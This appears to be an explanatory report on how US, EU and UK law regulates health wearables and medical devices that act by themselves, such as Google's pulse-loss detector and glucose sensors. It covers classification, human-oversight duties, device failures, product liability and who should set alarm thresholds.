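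In *The Heart of the Matter*, Burton, Clayville and colleagues ask whether a fictional heart patient's defibrillator, a control system or a human monitor should be able to decide not to resuscitate him. They argue that such automated decisions depend on judgments about the value of different lives, such as a child's against an older person's, and that programmers may know little about the lives of the people they design for.

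Google asks for the wearer's date of birth during setup. A maker could use age to estimate how likely a cardiac arrest is, which would make the probability in the threshold rule more accurate. But if it also used age to reduce the value of a rescue, the device could work against older wearers' survival. An 80-year-old's watch would then need stronger evidence than a 30-year-old's before it called for help, and neither the wearer nor the dispatcher could tell.

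## Which laws and standards apply?

Which laws and standards apply depends mostly on a product's intended use. In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom apply a similar test. The same optical sensor can therefore be used in a fitness gadget that no regulator has examined and in a medical device that needed clinical testing, depending on what the maker claims and what the software does with the readings.

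### One sensor, two legal categories

Under *General Wellness* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January, the FDA does not intend to check whether general wellness products meet its rules for medical devices. To qualify, a product must serve only purposes such as fitness, sleep or stress management. It must also be low risk, which excludes anything that pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people unless specific controls are in place.

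The table applies the guidance, and the FDA's decisions on Google's products, to watches that shine light into the wrist.

| What the maker offers | Status in the US |
|---|---|
| Pulse and blood oxygen readings during exercise and hiking | General wellness |
| Blood pressure shown alongside sleep and recovery, with validated values | General wellness |
| Blood pressure readings for deciding on medication | Medical device |
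| Notification of a possible irregular heart rhythm | Medical device |
| A call for help when the pulse disappears | Medical device |

The second row shows the main change. According to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the policy now expressly covers non-invasive wearables that estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose and similar values. The maker may not present the product as a substitute for an authorised medical device or use it to guide treatment. If the product shows values that look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. A glucose sensor with tiny needles still falls outside the policy because it pierces the skin, even if the maker sells it only for learning about food.

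The FDA looks at a product's advertising, user interface and function when deciding whether the device rules apply, so a disclaimer in the small print isn't enough to avoid them. The rules do apply if the product has an alarm that calls for specific medical action. Google's breathing emergency feature would therefore probably need FDA authorisation before Google could sell it in the US, although a watch that only displays blood oxygen on a hike would not.

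The line is less clear for milder messages. When a reading falls outside its usual range, a wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give continuing alerts to manage a condition. Most wearers would take such a suggestion to mean that something is abnormal, even without that word. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), expects ambiguities in the new policy to cause practical difficulties.

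Fall detection is also hard to classify. A fall is an accident, not a disease, and none of the guidance's examples involves a product that calls for help after one. A maker would have a much weaker argument that it was selling a wellness product if it advertised the same feature for detecting fainting caused by heart disease.

The policy spares makers the cost of a medical review for products that can do little direct harm. But the FDA points out that being in the wellness category doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. Two watches may display the same blood pressure reading even though only one maker has had to prove its watch's accuracy to a regulator.

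### How the FDA cleared a watch that calls for help

Google's pulse detector reached the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Fitbit, which Google owns, compared the detector with its own irregular rhythm notifications. Both products analyse light signals from the wrist, are available without a prescription, and do not claim to give a diagnosis.

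The comparison is generous, because a rhythm notification tells a person who is awake about a possible long-term condition, whereas the pulse detector calls emergency services for someone who may be dying. In its summary, Fitbit describes the two products' uses as similar and concludes that their technical differences raise no new questions of safety. The FDA accepted this, but it also relied on the results of new clinical tests.

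The detector is a Class II device, the middle of the three US risk classes. Makers of such devices must meet "special controls", requirements that the FDA writes for each type of product. The controls for this type appear in AGORA's *Photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use*, an unofficial copy of the regulation. The maker must:

- test the algorithm clinically under the conditions in which people will use it
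- verify the software, analyse its hazards and document the algorithm's inputs and outputs
- show that the device can recognise a usable signal
- show that people can operate it from the labelling alone, interpret its output and understand when to seek medical care
- describe the clinical tests in the labelling, along with situations in which the device may perform poorly.

The controls set no minimum sensitivity and no maximum rate of mistaken calls, and they do not mention emergency services. The FDA wrote them for software that identifies irregular rhythms. It later placed "loss of pulse notification software" under the same regulation, as its *Product Classification* shows. The requirement that users understand when to seek care makes sense for a rhythm notification but can't help someone whose heart has stopped.

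To test usability, Fitbit recruited 19 people, 16 of whom were intended users, and asked each to judge whether they were one. The participants then tried a simulated version of the feature, including the setup, the check-ins and the emergency call. A test of this size can reveal a confusing screen but can't show how often people with heart disease would turn the feature on despite the warning.

US regulators do not treat the software as life-sustaining or life-supporting, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA data. Fitbit needed to supply only the FDA's "basic" level of software documentation. This is reasonable in that the wearer's body does not depend on the watch to function, as it might on a ventilator. But someone whose heart stops with nobody nearby may have no other way to get help.

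After clearance, the maker must also maintain a quality system and report adverse events linked to the device. These reports probably miss many undetected arrests, as the maker's own feedback does. The FDA states in its letter that it does not evaluate warranties or contract liability, so clearance does not settle who pays when a device fails.

### Changing a threshold after clearance

A maker can ask the FDA to approve some future software changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use artificial intelligence. In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission for each one.

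Google's pulse detector has no such plan, according to 510k Database's *K242967 Loss of Pulse Detection*. If Google wants to change the detection threshold, the company itself must first judge whether the change is significant enough to need a new FDA clearance. Even if it decides that none is needed, US quality rules require it to review, approve and document the change.

A change plan could give the regulator more control. For a pulse detector, the FDA could accept a range of thresholds and require Google to test sensitivity and errant calls after every change. The plan could also limit the total change since clearance, so that small updates could not add up to a large one. But the FDA would have to judge the whole range before anyone had used most of it.

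### Stricter expectations for devices that treat

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) sets more detailed expectations for closed-loop systems that deliver or remove energy or a substance, such as insulin, oxygen or an anaesthetic. A watch that calls an ambulance delivers no treatment, so the guidance does not cover it. Parts of it may apply to implants, but the FDA warns that implants raise additional questions, such as the effects of long-term use.

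Under the guidance, makers should plan for automation to fail. A device should detect unsafe conditions and switch to a "fallback mode", a simpler way of operating that lets the user take over. Insulin pumps that return to a background rate when they lose the sensor signal follow this principle. The maker should allow for the user's reaction time and tell the user why the mode changed and how much drug the device has already delivered.

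The FDA is also concerned about how automation affects users even when it works. Users may trust a device too much, stop checking it, lose track of the patient's condition or forget how to make the decisions themselves. A closed loop can also hide a patient's deterioration, because repeatedly raising the dose to hold blood pressure steady keeps the blood pressure alarm from sounding. The guidance therefore recommends showing the user current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

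The guidance recommends that makers tell the FDA whether the automation will determine the aims of treatment, for example by choosing a patient's target blood pressure. They should also explain where the device departs from accepted care, such as by relying on one measurement when a doctor would examine the whole patient. This gives the FDA a chance to question those aims before the device goes on sale. But the guidance is not binding, and it does not recommend that makers give the public the same explanation.

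### A US attempt to automate heart care

ADVOCATE, a programme run by the US federal health research agency ARPA-H, is trying to create a system that adjusts heart medication without a clinician approving every step. It will pay for software agents that monitor people with heart failure between appointments, provide some care autonomously and involve clinicians when needed. In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and patients often need repeated changes of dose.

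Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that the agent will connect to health records and wearables. It should be able to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as decide whether a patient is in heart failure or increase a dose. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) reports that Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, said it focuses on heart failure partly because the technology needs an intended use.

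The three teams ARPA-H has chosen to build the agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. One team, Updoc, plans to separate the software that talks to patients from a set of rules written by clinicians, which will check every proposed action before it happens. Stanford University will build a second AI system to watch the agents for unsafe recommendations. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

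Updoc's separation resembles the simple safeguards that worked in the diabetes simulations, and it seems wise to keep a conversational model from changing a dose by itself. The supervising system is harder to assess, because it could miss the same errors as the agents it checks. No product using either design has been authorised yet, so ADVOCATE shows what the US government wants to permit but doesn't show that the FDA has found it safe.

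### European rules on devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also defines a medical device by the maker's intended purpose, and it excludes software meant only for lifestyle and well-being. It sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For all but the simplest devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must check the maker's evidence before sale.

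Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that monitors the body's processes normally falls in class IIa, but it falls in class IIb if changes in the vital signs it monitors could put the patient in immediate danger. A pulse detector closely fits the IIb description. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls in class III, the highest class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, so a notified body could argue that a pulse detector belongs there.

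Rule 22 puts treatment devices in class III if their own diagnostic function largely determines how they manage the patient. Its examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators. European law thus separates devices that summon help from those that treat, much as the FDA's closed-loop guidance does. Shi notes that Google's pulse detector went on sale in the EU in 2024, before its US clearance.

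### Human oversight when seconds count

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include medical devices that use artificial intelligence and need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it.

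Article 14 ties human oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it, which leaves room for a system that acts before a person approves. Requiring approval for every emergency call would defeat the purpose of a pulse detector. On a watch, a conscious wearer can stop the call with the cancel button. Once the wearer is unconscious, the remaining oversight comes from the dispatcher who receives the call and from the maker, who can study alarms afterwards and correct the software.

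It is less clear whether this counts as effective oversight. The dispatcher can decline to send an ambulance but can't see why the watch raised the alarm, and nobody oversees the watch when it fails to raise one. The Act gives some oversight duties to deployers, the organisations that use a system, but people using a product for personal purposes are not deployers. A wearer therefore has no legal duty to supervise the watch, and the maker has to build the necessary controls into it.

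The Act also treats similar devices differently depending on how their software works. Google's detector uses a neural network, which makes it an AI system. The algorithm in the first DETECT trial applies fixed rules, and the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Article 14 might therefore not apply to a wristband using those rules, even if it made the same decision in the same emergency.

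### Later dates and an unfinished revision

None of these AI duties yet applies to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start for these devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table published by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidance.

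The device industry had hoped for a single procedure as well as a delay, and the European Parliament wanted to provide one by folding the AI requirements into the device rules. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* also concludes that such devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

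*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves regulation mainly to the industry's own legislation, because the two sets of rules might overlap. Medical devices face a similar overlap, but their makers got a different result. MedTech Europe reports that the Omnibus deal narrows the definition of a "safety component" and may allow limits on AI duties that duplicate protections in other laws, but falls short of the single procedure that makers wanted.

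Lawmakers are continuing the debate in a separate revision of the device rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the regulation of medical devices and amend the list in the AI Act that brings them under its high-risk rules. In June 2026 the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported on the negotiations. Governments welcomed the aims but needed more work before they could agree on a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. A maker planning a new watch must therefore prepare for duties that are due to apply in 2028 but that lawmakers may change before then.

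### The United Kingdom

Within the UK, Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulation, while Great Britain follows its own Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which took their risk classes from older EU directives. Those directives also placed vital-sign monitoring in class IIb when changes in the signs could mean immediate danger. Pharmacy Times (2025) reported that Google already offered its pulse detector in the UK when the FDA cleared it.

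In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator, set up a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare. It asked the commission to advise on a new framework and planned to publish recommendations in 2026. Makers must meet the existing device rules until the government or the agency amends them, because the commission's advice does not change the law by itself.

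### What the technical standards demand

Laws usually state a broad goal, such as acceptable risk, and leave technical standards to describe how a maker can reach it. Four international documents matter most for devices that act by themselves:

- **ISO 14971** requires the maker to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and keep checking whether its precautions work.
- **IEC 60601-1-8** requires alarms to signal how urgently someone must respond, based on how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen.
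- **IEC 60601-1-10** requires makers of closed-loop controllers to analyse disturbances, such as a meal or a second drug, and to plan what the device does when it can no longer control treatment safely.
- **IEC TR 60601-4-1** sets no binding requirements, but asks makers to describe how much a device does by itself and to include that autonomy in their analysis of risk.

The FDA recommends the first three in its closed-loop guidance. The three IEC documents concern medical electrical equipment, so they fit a bedside monitor or an insulin pump better than an app on a consumer watch. Still, one principle in the alarm standard is useful for watches. If a maker relies on an alert to reduce a risk, the FDA's guidance treats that alert as part of the alarm system and expects the maker to evaluate it. By that reasoning, the vibration that warns a wearer in time to cancel a mistaken call deserves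 the same scrutiny as the detector.

ISO 14971 has the widest reach because it applies to every kind of medical device. It defines harm broadly enough to include people other than the patient, so a maker should consider another caller whose ambulance arrives late because of a false alarm. But it leaves the maker to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could both follow it carefully and choose very different thresholds.

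### A watch that detects strokes

Suppose a company wants to sell a watch that anyone can buy, with a matching band for the other wrist. Its software, trained on recordings of stroke patients, checks for sudden weakness in one arm. If the software detects signs of a stroke, the watch vibrates and calls an ambulance unless the wearer cancels within 30 seconds.

In the United States this is clearly a medical device, because it names a disease and raises an alarm that requires urgent action. The company could avoid that classification by advertising the product as a pair of bands that compare arm movement during exercise and occasionally suggest seeing a health professional. But it would then have to drop the word "stroke" and the emergency call, which are the reasons to buy the product.

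The company would struggle to find an existing device to compare the watch with. Google's pulse detector analyses light signals, whereas this watch relies on movement. Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210* describes another category, software that predicts cardiovascular events from vital signs, but those products require a prescription, are used with other patient information, and may not direct treatment independently. The company would probably have to use the De Novo route, in which the FDA creates a category for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device and writes special controls for it.

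Clinical performance would then be the main obstacle. Even at the hospital arm-comparison algorithm's lower rate of 1.1 false alarms per person per day, a million wearers would get 1.1 million false alarms a day. If they failed to cancel 1 percent of those, their devices would place about 11,000 mistaken calls a day. No FDA rule defines this as too many, but a reviewer would have good reason to reject such a device.

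In the EU, the watch would need a notified body's approval. Rule 22 would not apply, because the watch gives no treatment. The notified body could place it in class III under Rule 11, because a missed stroke can cause death or permanent disability. The company might argue that the watch belongs in a lower class because it only summons help and doctors make the diagnosis. That argument is weaker for a missed stroke, because no doctor sees the patient until somebody else calls for help.

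From August 2028 the company would also have to satisfy the AI Act. The company's cancel button looks like the stop control that Article 14 describes, but a wearer having a stroke might mistakenly use it to refuse help. The company could add a second check, such as a call to a relative after a cancelled alarm, and would need to show that the check made oversight more effective without causing too much delay.

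Great Britain would require its own registration, though it accepts many devices approved under EU rules. In all three places, the company would have to analyse the harm from both missed strokes and false alarms. None of the rules would specify how many false alarms are acceptable for each stroke detected.

### Who sets the threshold and who learns the objective

In practice the maker proposes a threshold, and a regulator or notified body decides whether the device is acceptable. The regulator can refuse a device that misses too many emergencies or raises too many false alarms. But none of the rules described here requires the maker to ask wearers or dispatchers how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, and none gives emergency services a veto.

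Leaving the number open lets thresholds vary between products, which has some advantages. A fixed minimum sensitivity could keep a useful device off the market, and no single limit would suit both healthy people and those at high risk. Neither advantage is a reason to keep the judgment behind each threshold private.

Disclosure rules go somewhat further in Europe than in the United States. The US special controls for pulse software require makers to document the algorithm's inputs and outputs, but do not expressly require them to state what the engineers designed it to maximise. Under the EU's AI Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must include what the system is "designed to optimise for". Once this duty applies to medical devices, makers will have to record that information for notified bodies and authorities.

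Makers will not have to publish how many mistaken emergency calls they would accept to catch one more real emergency. The Act requires instructions that describe a system's accuracy and known risks, and the US controls require a summary of clinical tests in the labelling, so a wearer can find out how many emergencies a device missed in testing.

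## Who answers when a device fails?

An alarm or an emergency call depends on a sensor, the maker's software, often a phone, a network, and a company that keeps them all working. Each of these has failed in devices that people relied on, and which one failed affects whom an injured person can hold responsible.

### Failures on record

On 5 February 2025 the FDA (2025) warned that phones had silenced alarms from diabetes devices. Many glucose sensors send their alarms through an app, and users had reported alarms that never arrived or that they didn't hear. Some phones were in "do not disturb" mode, or had put the app to sleep because nobody had opened it for a while. Wireless earphones or a car's audio system could lower the volume or block the sound, and an operating system update could leave the app unsupported. In its press release, the FDA said that these users thought they had set up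 their alerts, and that missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths, but it didn't say how many.

The agency told users to turn off automatic system updates until the device maker confirmed that its app would still work, and to check their alert settings at least once a month. But some updates fix security problems, and following this advice can delay those fixes. Responsibility is hard to assign because the device maker wrote the app, another company changed the phone, and the user connected the earphones.

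On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction covering about three million FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors in the United States, roughly half of them already used or expired. Some sensors from one production line could show glucose as lower than it was. A wearer who believes a false low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, which pushes high glucose higher. A closed-loop pump using the same reading could reduce insulin automatically.

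Abbott had by then received reports worldwide of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Of these, 57 of the events and none of the deaths were in the United States. By 7 January 2026 it had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to the FDA. Nobody has established that the sensors caused all of these, and the count leaves out any injury that nobody connected with a sensor.

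A lawsuit concerns a US death that Abbott's November figures can't include. According to McCune Law Group, which represents the plaintiff, Michael Ford, a 68-year-old Californian, died a week before the announcement. His sensor allegedly showed 68 mg/dL when his glucose was 551, and he ate sugar to correct the supposed low. The plaintiff also alleges that Abbott already knew about the defect from internal testing. Večernji list's *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*, relaying NBC News, reports at least three class actions and Abbott's response that it has found and removed the cause.

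Users of the Argus II retinal implant lost support when its maker, Second Sight, got into financial trouble. The implant gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of sight, using a camera in a pair of glasses. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) reports that Second Sight wrote to users in July 2019 to say it would stop producing the implant but would support them for years to come. In March 2020 the company ran out of money, dismissed most of its staff and sold its equipment, without telling users. Some found out only when they needed help and nobody answered the phone. Another user, Ross Doerr, heard about the layoffs when he rang his therapist at the company, who had just lost her job. When his doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, Doerr couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe for him, and he concluded that "lifetime support" lasts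 only as long as the company that promises it.

In *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, Powell and Zhou (2026) attribute the failure to high costs, too few eligible patients and surgeons' reluctance to learn a new procedure. Nearly $300 million in investment and grants had produced about $32 million in revenue. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what a company owes people when its device has become part of them. A lawsuit is a poor remedy when the company has no money to pay damages, and damages wouldn't replace the engineers who knew how the implant worked.

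No report from 2026 appears to document a death caused by a watch that failed to call for help, but several describe lost connections or lost readings. Google will end Safety Signal on the cellular Pixel Watch 2 and 3 by the end of the year, according to Diaz (2026), in *Google prepares to end support for 'Safety Signal' on past-gen Pixel Watch*. The service is part of a paid subscription and connects a watch that has no mobile plan when its wearer has left the phone at home. Sharma and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google could soon take away an important Pixel Watch 2 and 3*, list fall detection and Emergency SOS among the features it supports. They don't list pulse detection, though that also needs a connection to place a call. The sensors will keep working, but watches that rely on the service will lose their connection because Google is withdrawing it.

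In March 2026, Google also fixed a fault affecting 911 calls on the original Pixel Watch, months after official support had ended (Android Authority, *The original Pixel Watch is getting its first new update*, 2026). The fault was in the software of the modem, which connects the watch to the mobile network. Google did not disclose exactly what had gone wrong.

Other faults kept software from getting data from working sensors. Android Authority's *Health sensors on Google wearables are breaking down at an awkward moment* reports that an update in the spring stopped blood-oxygen and skin-temperature tracking for some owners. In July, Google said it was developing a fix for permission errors that blocked sensor data, according to Android Authority's *Google is working on a fix for those annoying Pixel Watch permissions* (2026). Neither article establishes whether emergency detection stopped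 too. But in August Google launched a breathing emergency feature that depends on blood-oxygen readings, so a repeat of the spring fault could now disable that feature as well as health tracking.

Apple faces a pending proposed class action over a slower kind of failure, the loss of software support. Levine (2026), in *Apple Watch Software Support Class Action Lawsuit*, reports that owners accuse the company of ending support while their watches still had useful life.

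### Acting wrongly and failing to act

In most of the United States, a stranger who watches someone collapse has no legal duty to help. The common law generally holds people responsible for harm they cause, not for harm they could have prevented. A company that sells a watch without a pulse detector therefore has no legal duty to help a wearer whose heart stops.

The position changes once somebody undertakes a rescue. Section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US case law that many courts follow, covers anyone who provides a service, even free of charge, that they should recognise as necessary for another person's safety. They are liable for physical harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk or if the other person relied on the service.

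Suppose a woman who lives alone gives up her alarm pendant because her new watch detects falls and a lost pulse. If a careless software update then disables both features, her family could argue that she relied on them and was worse off than if she had never bought the watch. If a man had turned on the same features but changed nothing else about his life, his family would have a weaker case.

Product liability law gives a second route, because liability depends on whether the product was defective. The maker of a faulty smoke alarm can't defend itself by pointing out that the alarm didn't start the fire. Google's Pramod Rudrapatna told Tom's Guide that the Pixel Watch is "conceptually, like an airbag on your wrist". The comparison also fits the law, since US courts have long held car makers liable for the additional injuries that a badly designed car causes in a crash, even when another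 driver caused the crash.

With a missed cardiac arrest, however, the additional injury is very hard to prove. On the earlier optimistic assumption, a prompt call raises survival of an unwitnessed arrest from 4 to 20 percent. If 100 wearers' watches wrongly fail to call, four wearers survive anyway and 96 die. Working watches would have saved 16 of those 96, but nobody can tell which 16. For each family, the chance that the defect caused the death is one in six. US courts normally require it to be more likely than not, so all 96 families could lose.

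The law deals more readily with a device that gives wrong information than with one that gives no warning. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance of survival, but mostly in malpractice cases against doctors. A claim like the Ford family's is more conventional, because a false reading allegedly led a man to do something that harmed him.

Mistaken emergency calls seldom lead to claims either. If an ambulance arrives late because its crew was checking on a watch owner who was only asleep, the patient who waited will probably never know why.

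### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit in the United States

A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the FDA's. Since most injury claims rest on state law, this can stop a lawsuit before any court considers whether the device was defective.

The plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker because it was substantially equivalent to an older product. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that this kind of review compares a device with its predecessor and doesn't set a specific federal safety standard for it.

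*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A catheter had burst during an operation to widen a patient's artery. The device had passed the FDA's strictest review, premarket approval, after which a maker needs permission for any design change that affects safety. The Court held by eight votes to one that a state jury could not demand a different design. It reasoned that a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the same design helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and had not meant to take away their remedies.

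| Device | FDA review | Injury claims under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted, wearable and home defibrillators | Premarket approval | Mostly barred |
| Implanted heart-attack alarm | Premarket approval | Mostly barred |
| Google's pulse detector, Abbott's Libre 3 sensors | Clearance | Generally allowed |
| Watch sold only for fitness | None | Allowed |

Even for approved devices, patients can sue if the maker broke a federal requirement, for example by building a defibrillator that didn't match the approved design. They need evidence of the breach, which is usually in the maker's files. For cleared devices, a court might still block a claim that the maker should have given a warning that conflicts with one the FDA specifically required.

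As a result, someone may have a claim over a watch that fails but not over an implant that shocks them by mistake. This difference is defensible if the stricter review catches bad designs. But approval happens before most patients use the device, and *Riegel* protects the approved design even if later use suggests it is a bad one.

### The new European rules

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness. It expressly treats software as a product and also covers digital services that a product needs to work. Its preamble gives the example of a health monitoring service that uses a product's sensors. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, so volunteers who write insulin-dosing code would normally fall outside it.

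The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The date applies to each unit rather than each model, so the old rules, from 1985, cover a watch that Google supplied in November 2026, while the new rules cover an identical one supplied in January 2027. The old rules cover every watch in the 2026 cases above.

Five of its rules matter most for devices that summon help:

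- **Purpose.** If a product exists to prevent harm, a court must take into account any failure to do so when judging whether it is defective. The preamble mentions smoke alarms.
- **Updates.** A maker can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update it controlled, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- **Evidence.** Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
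- **Presumed defects.** The court presumes a defect if the maker withholds that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows them to be likely.

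The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on updates doesn't require a company to supply them, so it may still end support, but it bears the risk if someone is then hurt. Liability is less clear when a connection is withdrawn. Under the preamble, internet access doesn't count as part of the product, but a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection drops. A watch that stopped placing calls without alerting its wearer would be a good test case.

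The evidence rule will probably help least after a missed cardiac arrest. Google stores data from suspected losses of pulse, so there may be nothing to disclose if the first sensor test misses the arrest. The one-in-six problem also remains, because a claimant who must show that a causal link is "likely" faces the same survival figures.

A defect is easier to prove when it may affect a whole batch. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of such devices has a potential defect, every device in the group can count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device had failed. The new directive keeps this approach. A European whose sensor came from a faulty production line could benefit from it, but would still need to show that the sensor caused their injury.

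Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a parliament is late, an injured wearer can't sue the maker under the directive itself, because a directive binds governments, not companies. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the wearer may have a claim against the state for the delay.

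The EU's device regulation also partly addresses the Second Sight problem by requiring makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to their size and the device's risk. That cover could compensate someone injured by a defect, but it doesn't pay for repairs or advice after a company closes.

### Excluding the people most at risk

Google excludes people with a known high risk of sudden cardiac death from the intended users of its pulse detector, partly for technical reasons. Jake Sunshine told Tom's Guide that the newer breathing feature looks for a pattern that "really shouldn't be present in otherwise healthy individuals", namely a sudden fall in blood oxygen from a normal level in a person who then doesn't respond. The same reading is weaker evidence of an emergency in someone whose oxygen is often low. Heart disease complicates pulse detection in a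 similar way, and a company that hasn't tested its product on these patients shouldn't imply that it works for them.

The objection to this exclusion is that the maker knows people with heart disease will wear the watch. A son who buys one for his mother because of her heart disease is doing what the advertising encourages. People with undiagnosed disease can't follow the exclusion because they don't know it applies to them. The exclusion also benefits the maker, which can sell the watch to everyone while promising nothing to the wearers most likely to need it to work.

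Courts in either jurisdiction can hold a maker liable despite such a disclaimer. US product law generally holds makers responsible for uses they could reasonably foresee. Under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, a contract term that limits compensation for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable. The EU directive forbids makers from excluding by contract their liability to an injured person, and according to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

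A disclaimer still gives users information, so a watch whose instructions state that it missed about a third of test events isn't obviously defective because it misses one more. A family would have a better case if an update had made the detector worse than its published figures, or if Google had found that it hardly worked in people with heart failure and hadn't disclosed it. The exclusion is therefore a reasonable statement of what Google has tested, but a weak reason for ignoring what happens to excluded people who wear the watch anyway.

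### What liability does to the threshold

Ideally, a maker would pay for both kinds of mistake in proportion to the harm they do. In the earlier example of the suppressed alarm, the right threshold was about 0.1 percent, but the maker preferred a much higher one because it bore almost none of the harm from missed arrests. Stricter liability for missed arrests would correct the imbalance.

It could also overcorrect. If the maker in that example had to pay for 10 percent of the harm from missed arrests but only 1 percent of the harm from mistaken calls, its best threshold would fall to about 0.01 percent. The watch would then call even when an arrest was only a tenth as likely as the rule requires, and the harm would fall on dispatchers, who rarely sue.

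The figures are invented. Since few successful claims over missed arrests are likely, the courts probably have little influence on thresholds at present. Liability may have more effect on updates. US quality rules require makers to document changes to a cleared device, so a family could ask whether the previous version would have detected the arrest. A maker considering a higher threshold has to take that comparison into account. Lowering a threshold carries less legal risk, because federal rules of evidence don't allow a claimant to use a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier version was defective.

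A maker worried about lawsuits has cheaper options than changing the threshold. It can narrow the intended use, publish a cautious sensitivity figure or leave the feature out. Leaving it out is the safest option legally, because the maker has no duty to rescue, but the worst for wearers, whose watches would then detect no cardiac arrests.

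## How should these decisions be governed?

Courts act only after an injury, and few lawsuits over a missed cardiac arrest are likely to succeed, so most control over these devices has to come beforehand. The maker could decide how the device acts, or the wearer could configure it. A doctor could prescribe it and set limits. A regulator could require a minimum level of performance, or a public emergency system could accept only devices that meet its terms. A country can combine these arrangements, as the US does when the FDA clears a detector whose threshold Google chose.

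Two cases show how the arrangements differ. In one, a woman falls asleep on her arm, her watch loses her pulse, and she sleeps through the countdown. In the other, a man who lives alone collapses with his heart stopped, and his watch raises no alarm.

In the last case, a maker raises the threshold on a million watches overnight. Suppose this halves mistaken calls from 46,000 to 23,000 a year but lowers sensitivity from 67 to 60 percent. On the earlier estimate of 400 to 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, the watches would detect 28 to 70 fewer of them each year.

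| Who is in control | False alarm at night | Missed arrest | Changed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Can correct every watch, but bears little of the cost | Probably never hears of it | Decides alone |
| Wearer | Can choose a longer countdown for the night | Could have chosen a more sensitive setting | Can refuse, if the maker asks |
| Doctor | Can adjust the settings after a complaint | May hear of the death and review other patients | Has to recheck each patient |
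| Regulator | Can limit errant calls, if the tests include sleep | Can act if the detector falls below the minimum | Can demand new tests |
| Emergency system | Can count errant calls by product | Can compare ambulance records with its list of wearers | Can require notice and suspend the product |

The maker can act fastest, and only it has the sensor data. The new threshold avoids 330 to 820 mistaken calls for each detection it loses. That may be a fair trade, but the maker can choose it without asking the wearers who lose protection or the dispatchers who gain time.

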